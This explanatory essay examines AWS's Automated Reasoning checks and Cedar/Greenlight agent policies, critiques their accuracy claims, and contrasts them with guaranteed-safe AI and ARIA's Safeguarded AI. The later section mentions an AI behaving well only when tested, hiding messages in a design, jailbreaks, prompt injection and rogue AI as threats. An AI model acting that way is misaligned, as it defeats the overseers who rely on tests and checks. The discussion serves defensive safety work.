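# Byron Cook's logical checks on AI output: their limits, and a comparison with guaranteed-safe AI

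## What Byron Cook proposes and how the checks work

Automated reasoning is the use of software to prove or disprove statements by formal logic. For most of its history, a small community of specialists used it to show that a piece of hardware or software could not go wrong in some specified way. A newer use is checking the output of large language models, which write fluent answers that are sometimes false. Companies increasingly let these models act as agents, which move money or change records by calling other software. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells tools that test a model's answers and actions against written rules. Researchers including David Dalrymple, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio have a more ambitious aim, which they call guaranteed-safe AI. They want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world outside it.

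Byron Cook is the scientist most closely associated with Amazon's tools. He is a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS, where he founded the Automated Reasoning Group over a decade ago. He is also a professor at University College London and a program manager at DARPA, the US defense research agency, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026).

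### Cook's argument

Cook set out his case in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, an interview with Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, on All Things Distributed. Cook starts with customers, who tell him they want AI to replace slow procedures, such as the line at a city's department of buildings, but hold back because they cannot rely on it to do the right thing. Few people would let an agentic investment system move money in and out of their bank accounts.

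In a keynote reported by Mzekandaba (2026) in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate succeeds only about 35% of the time when it runs through 1,000 loops. (The exact figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.) This holds only if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. The estimate is pessimistic, since agents can sometimes catch and repair their own mistakes. Still, it explains why a bank might not care much whether a model is right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

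Cook treats a definition of good and bad behavior as a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. In one of his examples, a bank's agents must not share information between its consumer and investment wings. In another, a program must strictly alternate its calls to two procedures, p() and q(), so that neither runs twice in a row. He calls the second rule a temporal specification because it concerns the order of events. Both rules are precise enough that any run of the system either obeys or breaks them, so software can try to prove that no possible run breaks them, or find one that does. Tests cannot provide such a proof for a large system because they cover only the cases that someone thought to try.

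Cook concludes from this that the "only way" to deliver trust is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic procedures such as theorem provers. "Only" seems too strong, since people trust many things that nobody has proved anything about. It is hard to dispute the narrower claim that, where someone can write the specification, proof gives an assurance about untried cases that testing does not. Cook wants proof only where an AI needs this kind of trust, which in his view includes banking but not helping to write poetry.

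According to Vogels, Cook's team has proved the correctness of Amazon's authorization engine (which decides who may do what), its cryptographic implementations and its virtualization layer (which keeps customers apart on shared machines). Parno (2026), in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, describes further proofs about key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine, part of that virtualization software. Cook adds that engineers can run the existing proof tools on changes that AI coding tools make to code Amazon has already proved correct. A company-wide analysis also traces where data flows, to make sure that rules such as "credentials are never logged" are followed.

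This is good evidence that proof works at industrial scale on software, but weaker evidence that it works on chatbots. Program code already has an exact meaning, whereas a person or program must translate a refund policy or a chatbot's reply into logic before any proof can start. Cook lists that translation among the biggest open challenges.

### Rules, solvers and translation

A logical rule here is a statement about variables. A variable stands for something that differs from case to case, such as whether it is low season (true or false) or the admission fee (a number). An example of a rule is "If it is low season, the fee is 75% of the regular fee." A list of rules limits which combinations of values can occur together.

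An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. If they can, the solver returns values that satisfy them. To prove that a conclusion follows from some rules and facts, one asks the solver for a case where the rules and facts hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion always follows. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample that a person can check by hand. Amazon's answer checks use an open-source solver, cvc5, which also runs inside an older Amazon security product, IAM Access Analyzer, as University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* explains. IAM Access Analyzer shows customers who can reach which of their cloud resources.

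Solvers cannot take English as input, so a language model first translates the text into logic, a step called autoformalization. This step makes it possible to sell the approach to airlines and insurers, which have plenty of policy documents but probably no logicians. However, the language model can make mistakes in the translation, and the solver, though mathematically rigorous, relies on that translation. Much of the design of Amazon's service is meant to contain these mistakes.

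### From document to finding

The service is called Automated Reasoning checks, and An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works. Cook is one of the authors. They illustrate it with a short price policy for a park:

- Regular admission is $50, and low-season admission is 75% of that.
- Seniors (over 65) get a 40% discount. Any discount brings a flat $10 processing fee.
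- Visitors can cover up to half of the final admission with credits. A credit counts for $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells credits in fives. Anyone who uses credits has their discount capped at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

Before a chatbot goes live, the service turns such a document into a policy model, which is a set of variables and logical rules. It first splits the text into spans, because language models handle long and distracting material poorly. A language model then goes through each span, picks out the statements that logic can express, and writes them in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers. The low-season rule becomes `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`. The arrow means "if … then", and each operator comes before the things it operates on. If a line is malformed, the service sends it back to the language model with the reason it failed.

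The service then combines the variables and rules from all the spans. Variables from different spans may refer to the same thing under different names, so the service compares them using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning and merges the close ones. It renames variables that share a name but differ in meaning, and it removes duplicate rules. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

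People can then vet the policy model, though this step is optional. An automatic check flags contradictory rules and unused variables. Reviewers can read the rules in structured English generated from fixed templates, without a language model that might embellish them. They can also write test questions with the verdict they expect, or let the solver generate test cases from the rules. The solver has proved what the rules imply in each generated case, so if a reviewer disagrees with the result, the fault must be in the rules. With a handwritten question, the fault could also lie in the translation of the question. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also describes a fidelity report, which scores how well the rules cover the source document and links each rule to the statements it is based on.

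Once the chatbot is running, several language models (three in the paper's main setup) separately translate each question and answer into pairs of a premise P and a conclusion C. The premise holds the facts of the case, and the conclusion holds what the chatbot claims about it. The solver then compares the translations by meaning, so differences in wording don't matter. A pair's confidence score is the share of translations that entail "if P then C" without ruling out P itself. The second condition is needed because a translation that rules out P entails "if P then C" for any C. By default, all three translations must agree. If two models translate an answer as saying that the visitor may not enter and one translates it as saying the opposite, the two readings score 2/3 and 1/3, and neither goes forward.

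For a pair that passes, the solver works out how P and C relate to the policy model, M. Here, "entails" means that the right side holds in every case where the left side does.

| Finding | Condition | Illustration from the park |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C | "In low season, admission before discounts is $37.50." |
| Invalid | M and P entail not-C | "In low season, admission before discounts is $50." |
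| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor not-C | "You have $50, so you can get in." (It depends on the season and on credits.) |
| Impossible | M entails not-P | The visitor put 20 credits toward a $30 fee, which breaks the half-price cap. |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | Two models read "no entry", one reads "entry". |
| NoTranslations | The text does not fit the model's variables | "Dogs are welcome." |

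Another finding, TooComplex, covers text or translations that exceed a size limit. The service checks for Impossible before Valid because contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so an answer based on them would otherwise pass as Valid.

Only a result of Valid counts as approval. Satisfiable means the answer could be true or false depending on something nobody has stated, so the service returns two scenarios, one where the answer holds and one where it fails. For Valid, Invalid and Impossible, it returns the rules behind the result, which an outside theorem prover can recheck. The customer's application, not the service, decides whether to show the answer, have a language model rewrite it using the feedback, or ask the user for more detail. An and colleagues report that wrong approvals made up less than 1% of all decisions in their main test, a figure that covers the translation step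 as well as the solver.

### A senior with $35.40

Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks a park's chatbot whether they can visit in low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough. The translated premise is that the visitor is a senior, it is low season and the budget is $35.40. The conclusion is that the park does not allow entry. The solver looks for a case where the premise holds and the park allows the visitor in.

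| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| After the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 ($9 for credits, $23.125 in cash) |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits, the visitor would be 35 cents over budget. Buying credits shrinks the discount and raises the admission fee to $38.125, but 15 credits cost only $9 and cover $15 of that fee, which brings the total about six cents under budget. No other number of credits works, because ten leave the total at about $37.54 and twenty break the cap. So "not enough" does not follow from the rules, and the finding is Satisfiable. The two scenarios returned with the finding differ in whether the visitor buys credits, which a corrected answer should mention.

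Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer when An and colleagues asked them to judge it. Both models date from 2025, and current models may well do better. The example also suits the method unusually well, since the policy is short and almost entirely arithmetic.

### From answers to actions

Amazon has since applied the idea to agents, where a finding that an application can ignore would be of limited use. It previewed its product, AgentCore Policy, in December 2025 and released it in March 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that security engineers should treat a language model as untrusted, because nobody can guarantee in advance what it will decide. The model can affect the outside world only by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds, so Amazon puts a gateway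 between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

Checking tool calls is in one respect easier than checking answers. A tool call arrives as structured data, with a tool's name and fields such as the refund amount, so no language model has to interpret it, and identical requests get identical decisions. A language model is used earlier, to translate an administrator's plain-language instructions into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permissions. A solver-based analysis then checks the Cedar rules for mistakes. In one of AWS's examples, someone wrote a refund rule with "and" instead of "or", so it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" and can never permit anything. In another, an edit adds a condition to an exception, which makes the rule look stricter. But the condition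 narrows the exception, so the new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked.

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't handle Cook's example of p() and q(), where whether p() may run depends on which of the two ran last. Around the end of July 2026, Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent did earlier. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if someone approved that same sale within the previous hour.

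InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not support Dogwood's rules about history. These rules are also easy to get subtly wrong. In an example from Amazon, a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed ones. When three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same moment, all three go through because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requests instead stops the third. Dogwood also cannot yet require that something eventually happens. It can only require that something does not happen, and Cook wants assurance of both.

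AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 1, 2026, builds on this machinery. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, gives the fullest account of how it works. Greenlight drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. It uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and look for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a proposed rule, staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. Approved rules then go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, where the agent cannot change them.

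Frank Dickson, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), thinks the main advance is the analysis done before a rule takes effect. By his account, the solver searches the possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and it looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In Cook's bank example, one agent may have good reason to read consumer accounts and write to a shared folder, and the investment wing may have good reason to read that folder. Together, these permissions would let consumer account data reach the investment wing. If Dickson's description is right, Greenlight recovers at least some of the analysis that Dogwood gave up.

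Amazon's executives describe the result in absolute terms. Garman said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), an AWS director said that customers get 100% enforcement where they used to get 99.9%. The enforcement claim is reasonable for a rule as written, as long as every relevant call passes through the checkpoint. But misinterpretation is still possible, because a language model drafts the rules and can misread the documents it works from. Greenlight also does not yet cover multi-agent systems, such as the one in Cook's bank example, though AWS plans to add them.

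## Mistranslation, faulty rules and narrow coverage

Amazon's service can approve a false answer even if its solver never makes a mistake. The language models may mistranslate the answer, the rules may be wrong or incomplete, or the false part may concern something the rules do not cover. In each case the solver correctly proves something other than the answer the customer reads.

### Errors in translation

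If a language model reverses a comparison, so that "over 65" becomes "under 65", the result is still a well-formed formula, and the solver may reach the same verdict as it would with the right one. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* that the verdict alone then can't distinguish the two translations. They trained a language model to compare each formula with the original text instead. Its judgment is still statistical, but given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, it scores the faithful one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a vote among five samples.

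Clark and Katz (2026) take language models out of this step in *FOL-Proof*. They use a hand-built grammar of English to list the possible readings of a sentence, and they accept a translation only if a solver proves it equivalent to one of those readings. Their program abstains when it cannot finish the analysis, and it made no mistakes on the reasoning problems it answered. However, its logic has no arithmetic, so the program could not handle the park's prices. Clark and Katz also cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate translation. For example, "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same book.

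Amazon's main protection is to require three separate translations to agree. An and colleagues tested how well this works, using a public dataset of questions whose answers hold only under certain conditions. They made wrong answers out of correct ones, for example by deleting a condition or turning a yes into a no. This gave them 377 valid and 186 invalid question-answer pairs. They ran each of the 563 pairs three times, for 1,689 decisions, and nobody vetted the policy models beforehand. For comparison, they asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the same answers directly against the documents.

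| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Recall | Precision | Measured soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 14.9% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's check, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 16.9% | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| Amazon's check, single translation | 317 | 27 | 28.0% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judgments, all agree | 366 | 30 | 32.4% | 92.4% | 98.2% |
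| One language-model judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 55.0% | 92.7% | 97.1% |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the check approves, and precision is the share of approved answers that are correct. Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals almost in half.

Amazon's check was wrong in 5.6% of its approvals (10 of 179), only slightly below the 7.3% for the judge with extended thinking. That judge also approved nearly four times as many correct answers. Amazon's check does seem somewhat better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It was about eight times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one, compared with about six times for the judge. But this rests on only ten wrong approvals, which could come from as few as four pairs because each pair ran three times. Newer models would probably improve both methods, and it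 is unclear which would improve more.

*How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, an AWS post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, argues that a language-model judge cannot give a formal guarantee, because it is one probabilistic system checking another. That is true, but Amazon's check also depends on language models for the translation. Its real advantage over a judge is that it records the translation and the rules behind an approval, so an auditor can find exactly where something went wrong.

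The service does not always approve correct answers. In an outside trial reported in tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025), a consultant tested it on an imaginary insurer that covers at most 50 zombies per incident. The service rated the correct answer, that basic insurance does not cover 51 zombies, as Valid in one run and TranslationAmbiguous in another. tecRacer describes the input as identical, although the printed question has "hold" in one run and "held" in the other.

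### What measured soundness measures

Measured soundness is one minus the share of all decisions in which the check approved a wrong answer. Let *b* be the share of answers that are not valid, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of those answers that the check approves. Then:

measured soundness = 1 − *b* × *f*

In the main test, *b* was 33.0% and *f* was 1.8%. Their product is 0.6%, which gives the reported 99.4%.

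Under this formula, a poor check can get a high score in two ways. If it approves nothing, *f* is zero and it scores 100%. If it approves everything, *f* is one and its score is the share of answers that are valid, which would be 67% on this dataset but 99% for a chatbot that gets only 1% of its answers wrong.

Amazon's check approved 179 of 1,689 answers. Approving 179 answers at random would let through about 59 wrong ones and still score 96.5%. So most of the gap between 67% and 99.4% comes from approving so few answers, and the rest from choosing them well.

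An and colleagues acknowledge that their metric "rewards abstention", so they report recall next to it. They chose the metric because their customers run chatbots with thousands of interactions a day and want to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval. That is a sensible question for an operator, but a person who has just read an approved answer would care more about precision.

Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 5% of its answers were wrong and the check's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 99.4% and measured soundness to 99.9%. Recall and the false-positive rate are therefore better guides to how the check would perform on a new chatbot. These rates may also change, because real chatbots may not make the kinds of mistakes that the researchers produced mechanically, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

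### The advertised 99%

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) has a similar figure in its title, and Cook repeats it in his interview on All Things Distributed. None of the three sources names a test, dataset or metric.

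The published results do not support the claim as worded. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right, and in the main test it was 42.4%. Recall, the share of correct responses that were detected, was 14.9%. Only measured soundness reached 99% in that test, which is also the target An and colleagues set for it. The advertised number is therefore probably based on measured soundness, or on an unpublished test of something similar.

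The paper defends low recall by arguing that wrong approvals do far more harm than deferrals in regulated industries. A chatbot that wrongly promises someone a loan at 0% interest creates a problem for the bank, whereas if the check merely withholds approval, the application can revise the answer or pass it to an employee. Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses, this time with human vetting.

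This is a reasonable defense, but the 46% is the share of answers approved by the same check, and doesn't directly measure how many of them were correct. Rewriting an answer until it passes might also select for answers that exploit translation errors. The main dataset provides some evidence on this. Ten rounds of revision raised approvals there from 10.5% to 23.6%. After these revisions, the check had approved an answer to only one of the 14 questions that the documents do not answer, while the panel of three language-model judgments, put through the same procedure, had approved answers to nine. On the other hand, the panel rejected roughly two in five of the revised answers that Amazon's check had approved. This result is hard to interpret because the panel also rejects most correct answers.

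How much the deferrals matter depends on what the customer wants. An insurer whose staff already review every answer could save a lot of work if the check reliably clears 46% of them. A city that hopes to replace the line at its department of buildings would still need staff to review more than half of the answers.

### Choosing the safer translation

Requiring agreement helps only when translators make different mistakes. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, propose examining how translations differ instead of counting them. Both work at AWS, and they tested the method on rules for configuring cloud services, not on chatbot answers. For such rules, it makes sense to err on the strict side, because a formula that is too strict blocks some harmless configurations, while one that is too weak lets dangerous ones through.

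A language model first writes ten candidate formulas for a rule. A solver groups the equivalent ones and orders the groups by strength in a structure called an Entailment Graph. One formula is stronger than another if it allows only some of the cases that the other allows. The search starts at the strong end. Before each move to a weaker formula, the solver works out exactly which extra cases that formula would allow, and a language model judges whether those cases still satisfy the original English rule. The search moves on only if they do.

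One example rule requires all methods in a stage of Amazon's API Gateway to have logging enabled. Three of the ten candidate formulas required at least one method to exist and every method to have logging. Four others required only that any existing methods have logging, so they would pass a stage with no methods, which Amazon's intended rule treats as a violation. A majority vote picks the weaker formula, four to three, while the graph search keeps the stronger one.

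Acar and Goldweber proved that the selected formula is always strict enough if the language model never wrongly accepts a move. Wrongly rejecting one only leaves the formula stricter than necessary. This usefully narrows what the language model has to get right, but the model's judgments can still be wrong.

The first experiment used 64 existing rules. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent, leaving no choice to make. For the other 20, an expert judged that every formula the graph search selected was safe. Majority vote made an unsafe choice in five cases, or 25%. The researchers also removed the graph and asked the same language model about each candidate as a whole. It then made five unsafe choices and rejected every candidate in another six cases, which is good evidence that the small, specific questions help. But 20 cases is a small sample, and a method that made unsafe choices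 10% of the time would still avoid them in all 20 about one time in eight.

A larger experiment with 152 further statements, many of them altered versions of the original rules, did find failures. A language model flagged 13 suspicious selections, which the researchers inspected by hand. Three were unsafe because the language model had wrongly accepted a move. In two of them it treated "enabled" as the same as "ENABLED", although only the capitalized version turns encryption on. In the other ten, none of the candidates was strict enough, but the program selected one anyway. Acar and Goldweber count those ten as abstentions, because the search should have reported that it found nothing suitable, and arrive at 98% safe. Of the formulas that the program actually produced, 91% were safe.

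Both percentages are upper limits, because nobody inspected the selections that the language model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not flag. The same model also wrote the candidates and judged the moves, so it could have misread a rule the same way in all three tasks.

### Wrong or incomplete rules

A perfect translation of the answer is of little use if the rules are wrong. An and colleagues studied this problem using Ryanair's refund policy. They tested the rules that the service generated and a version that people had corrected on the same 62 items, which came from the policy itself, a language model and three people.

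| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 18) | 2 | 0 |
| Recall | 25% | 45.5% |
| Measured soundness | 96.8% | 100% |

Vetting clearly helped, but the 100% is based on only 18 wrong answers. The people correcting the rules ran some of the tests as they worked. About a third of the tests were held out, but the reported scores combine these with the rest. The corrections took several person-hours for this one policy, so vetting the 274-page document mentioned earlier could take a lot of work.

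One error involved passengers who were denied boarding. Under Ryanair's policy, customers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel, but exceptions later in the document include denied boarding. The service turned both statements into rules without making the second an exception to the first. For a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated, one rule required a refund and the other prohibited it. For the correct test answer, that such a passenger was eligible for a refund, the service returned Impossible and listed the two conflicting rules, which showed the reviewers what to fix.

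This worked because the service had included the exception in the rules. If the service had left it out, there would have been no conflict to find. The service would have marked the correct answer Invalid and approved "you are not eligible" as Valid, with a proof attached. To catch an omission like that, someone has to compare the rules with the document or write a test about denied boarding.

Some problems were in Ryanair's policy itself. Customers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't specify whether this includes customers who still took the flight. It is also unclear what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. No translator can resolve these questions, because someone at the airline has to decide what the policy should be.

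Cook told All Things Distributed that getting groups of people to agree on rules and their interpretation is one of the field's biggest challenges, alongside autoformalization. Amazon faced this problem when its engineers tried to settle the exact meaning of AWS's permission rules. He also cites copyright laws that require a work to be an author's original intellectual creation but also protect works that need no human creativity. A solver can find this kind of contradiction once someone has written both provisions in logic, but it cannot determine which should take precedence.

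### Matters outside the rules

A Valid result applies only to the parts of an answer that the policy model has variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy model has a variable for having a note but not for whether it is genuine, the service might approve the statement. Adding that variable would fix this case, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

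The service also does not protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. It checks whatever text it receives, manipulated or not. It cannot detect off-topic answers, may skip encoded text, and supports only US English. AWS recommends combining it with other filters that cover some of these gaps.

Many decisions cannot be reduced to precise rules. Another AWS post, republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), says that automated reasoning is unsuitable for ambiguous situations and for subjective decisions that need human judgment. In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, Peter van der Putten, head of the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, expects the preview version of the checks to be useful in narrow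 domains with known rules, but not as a general remedy for false answers.

Van der Putten also asks why companies don't just give the rules to the chatbot. One reason is that a model can misapply rules it has been given, as both Claude models did with the park's prices. In a related experiment, An and colleagues gave their panel of language-model judges the generated rules as well as the source document. Recall rose from 29.0% to 34.2%, but wrong approvals also rose, from 26 to 37.

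### Hard problems, delay and cost

The last of Cook's three challenges is that the underlying problems are NP-complete "if you're lucky" and otherwise undecidable. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If a problem is undecidable, no program can give the right answer in every case. Amazon's policy models can pose undecidable problems because they allow whole-number variables to be multiplied together.

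In practice, solvers handle many such problems. When one is too hard, the service times out or returns TooComplex, so the customer at least knows the check did not finish. AWS warns that this can happen with exponents and irrational numbers, and that validation takes longer as a policy gains variables.

Most customers will probably notice the delay first. An and colleagues report an average of 5 to 15 seconds per check, partly because each check needs three translations. The service also can't start until it has the complete answer, so a chatbot that waits for approval can't show its reply word by word. HKU SPACE AI Hub describes a faster case, an education company that has ten rules and cut its response time from between 8 and 13 seconds to 1.5 seconds. At the speeds An and colleagues report, an answer revised three times needs four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds, and Amazon charges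 for every check, even if it reaches no verdict.

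## The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Even without these faults, Amazon's checks would only show that an answer or action complies with a company's rules, not what effects it has in the world. Guaranteed-safe AI aims at proofs about those effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for a family of research agendas that several of its 17 authors were already pursuing.

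Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have much more capable systems in mind than a refund chatbot. In their view, an AI more intelligent than people would have a large advantage if its interests conflicted with theirs, and such a conflict could arise by accident. Developers might specify the wrong goal, or the system might fail to adopt the goal they specified.

### Why testing falls short

Developers mostly judge an AI model by testing it before release, which includes asking people to try to make it misbehave. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release.

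We also learn little from tests if the conditions of use differ from the test conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. They conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. (Strictly, such a record rules out only rates above about three per million miles, with 95% confidence.) But the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars. The problem is worse with advanced AI, because it can change the world it operates in, and a capable system might recognize a test and behave well only then. Attackers will also search for inputs that the testers missed.

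The paper cites bridge building as a precedent for a better approach. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade, an improvement the authors credit to a deeper theory of civil engineering. They accept that better tests could provide much stronger evidence than developers have today, but they expect that developers will need an explicit model of the world for systems that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophe.

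### World model, specification and verifier

A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a checkable bound on the probability that it does.

Guaranteed-safe AI needs a world model because many safety rules concern outcomes. Software can check from the output alone whether a drug-design program has produced a well-formed molecule, but to check whether the molecule would poison anyone, it also needs a description of what molecules do in the body.

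For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. The world model would describe the car's components, the road, the weather and the ways other people might behave. It can list a range of things a pedestrian might do instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the verifier must then show that the car obeys the rules in every case. While the car is driving, a monitor checks that conditions still match the model's assumptions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they don't.

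The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification in the model. A weaker guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate as computing power grows.

Every guarantee is relative to the world model, so errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε. A system that provably stays safe for *n* steps in the model then stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Garman's example of an agent that runs through 1,000 loops uses the same arithmetic.

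The paper grades the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The numerical grades can be compared only between options for the same component.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
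| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few tractable properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic in which neural networks tie some concepts to the world | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
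| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | That search, also guided by internal states |
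| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Engineers already achieve something like this for narrow systems, such as robots that must avoid collisions. This is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because someone would have to define "harmful" and model what people do with the advice.

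The method does not require anyone to understand or trust the AI. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. An untrusted AI could therefore do most of the work, as long as people trust the checker, the specification and the world model. Dalrymple, Tegmark and Bengio each build on the general scheme differently.

### Dalrymple and Safeguarded AI

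Dalrymple pursued the idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he compares untrusted AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside an engineered vessel. The AI would work in a sealed environment on a narrow task, such as designing a protective mask. It would prove that its design meets the specification, and only the design would leave the environment.

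A hostile AI might still hide something in the design, such as a message engraved on the mask. Dalrymple would therefore add perhaps 50 tie-breaking criteria, such as smoothness, until the AI can prove that only one best answer exists. The AI could then give only that answer or no answer. He guesses that tasks suited to this method generate 5–12% of GDP, which would be very valuable but leaves out most of what people want from AI.

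His world model would consist of explicit scientific theories that people have audited. It would let an AI prove statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%" rather than simulate the future. Neural networks could help with the proof. For example, a network could propose a solution to an equation for fluid flow, and the checker would measure how far that solution departs from the equation.

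ARIA started the program in mid-2024 with three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved that strand's £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

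ARIA's program page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes further changes in 2026. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, such as power grids, and made cybersecurity the first application. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor.

The program's political aim also changed. Its founders had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely and instead emphasizes making society more resilient. Verified software is a large part of that, which brings the program closer to the work Cook's team does on Amazon's own code.

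The new focus has good precedent in an earlier DARPA program, where software with formal proofs withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs has historically grown too fast with system size to be practical for large systems, and Ammann is betting that AI can change this. Dalrymple suggests demonstrating the approach with a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

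The world-modeling part is much less advanced. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that it was still theory and that he expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when the program ends. One ARIA-funded team has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains and is working with companies to test its methods, but these models are a long way from one that could contain a superintelligent AI.

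Dalrymple still thinks the original plan is technically feasible, but says it comes too late to keep dangerous AI from being deployed. In 2022 he predicted that it would take five to ten years, but he now thinks the world needed it by now. He also believes China's effort to make its own advanced chipmaking machines has removed the incentive for a joint slowdown. He now expects both rogue AIs and many well-behaved ones, and wants to give the well-behaved ones tools for proving things to each other so they can cooperate on defense.

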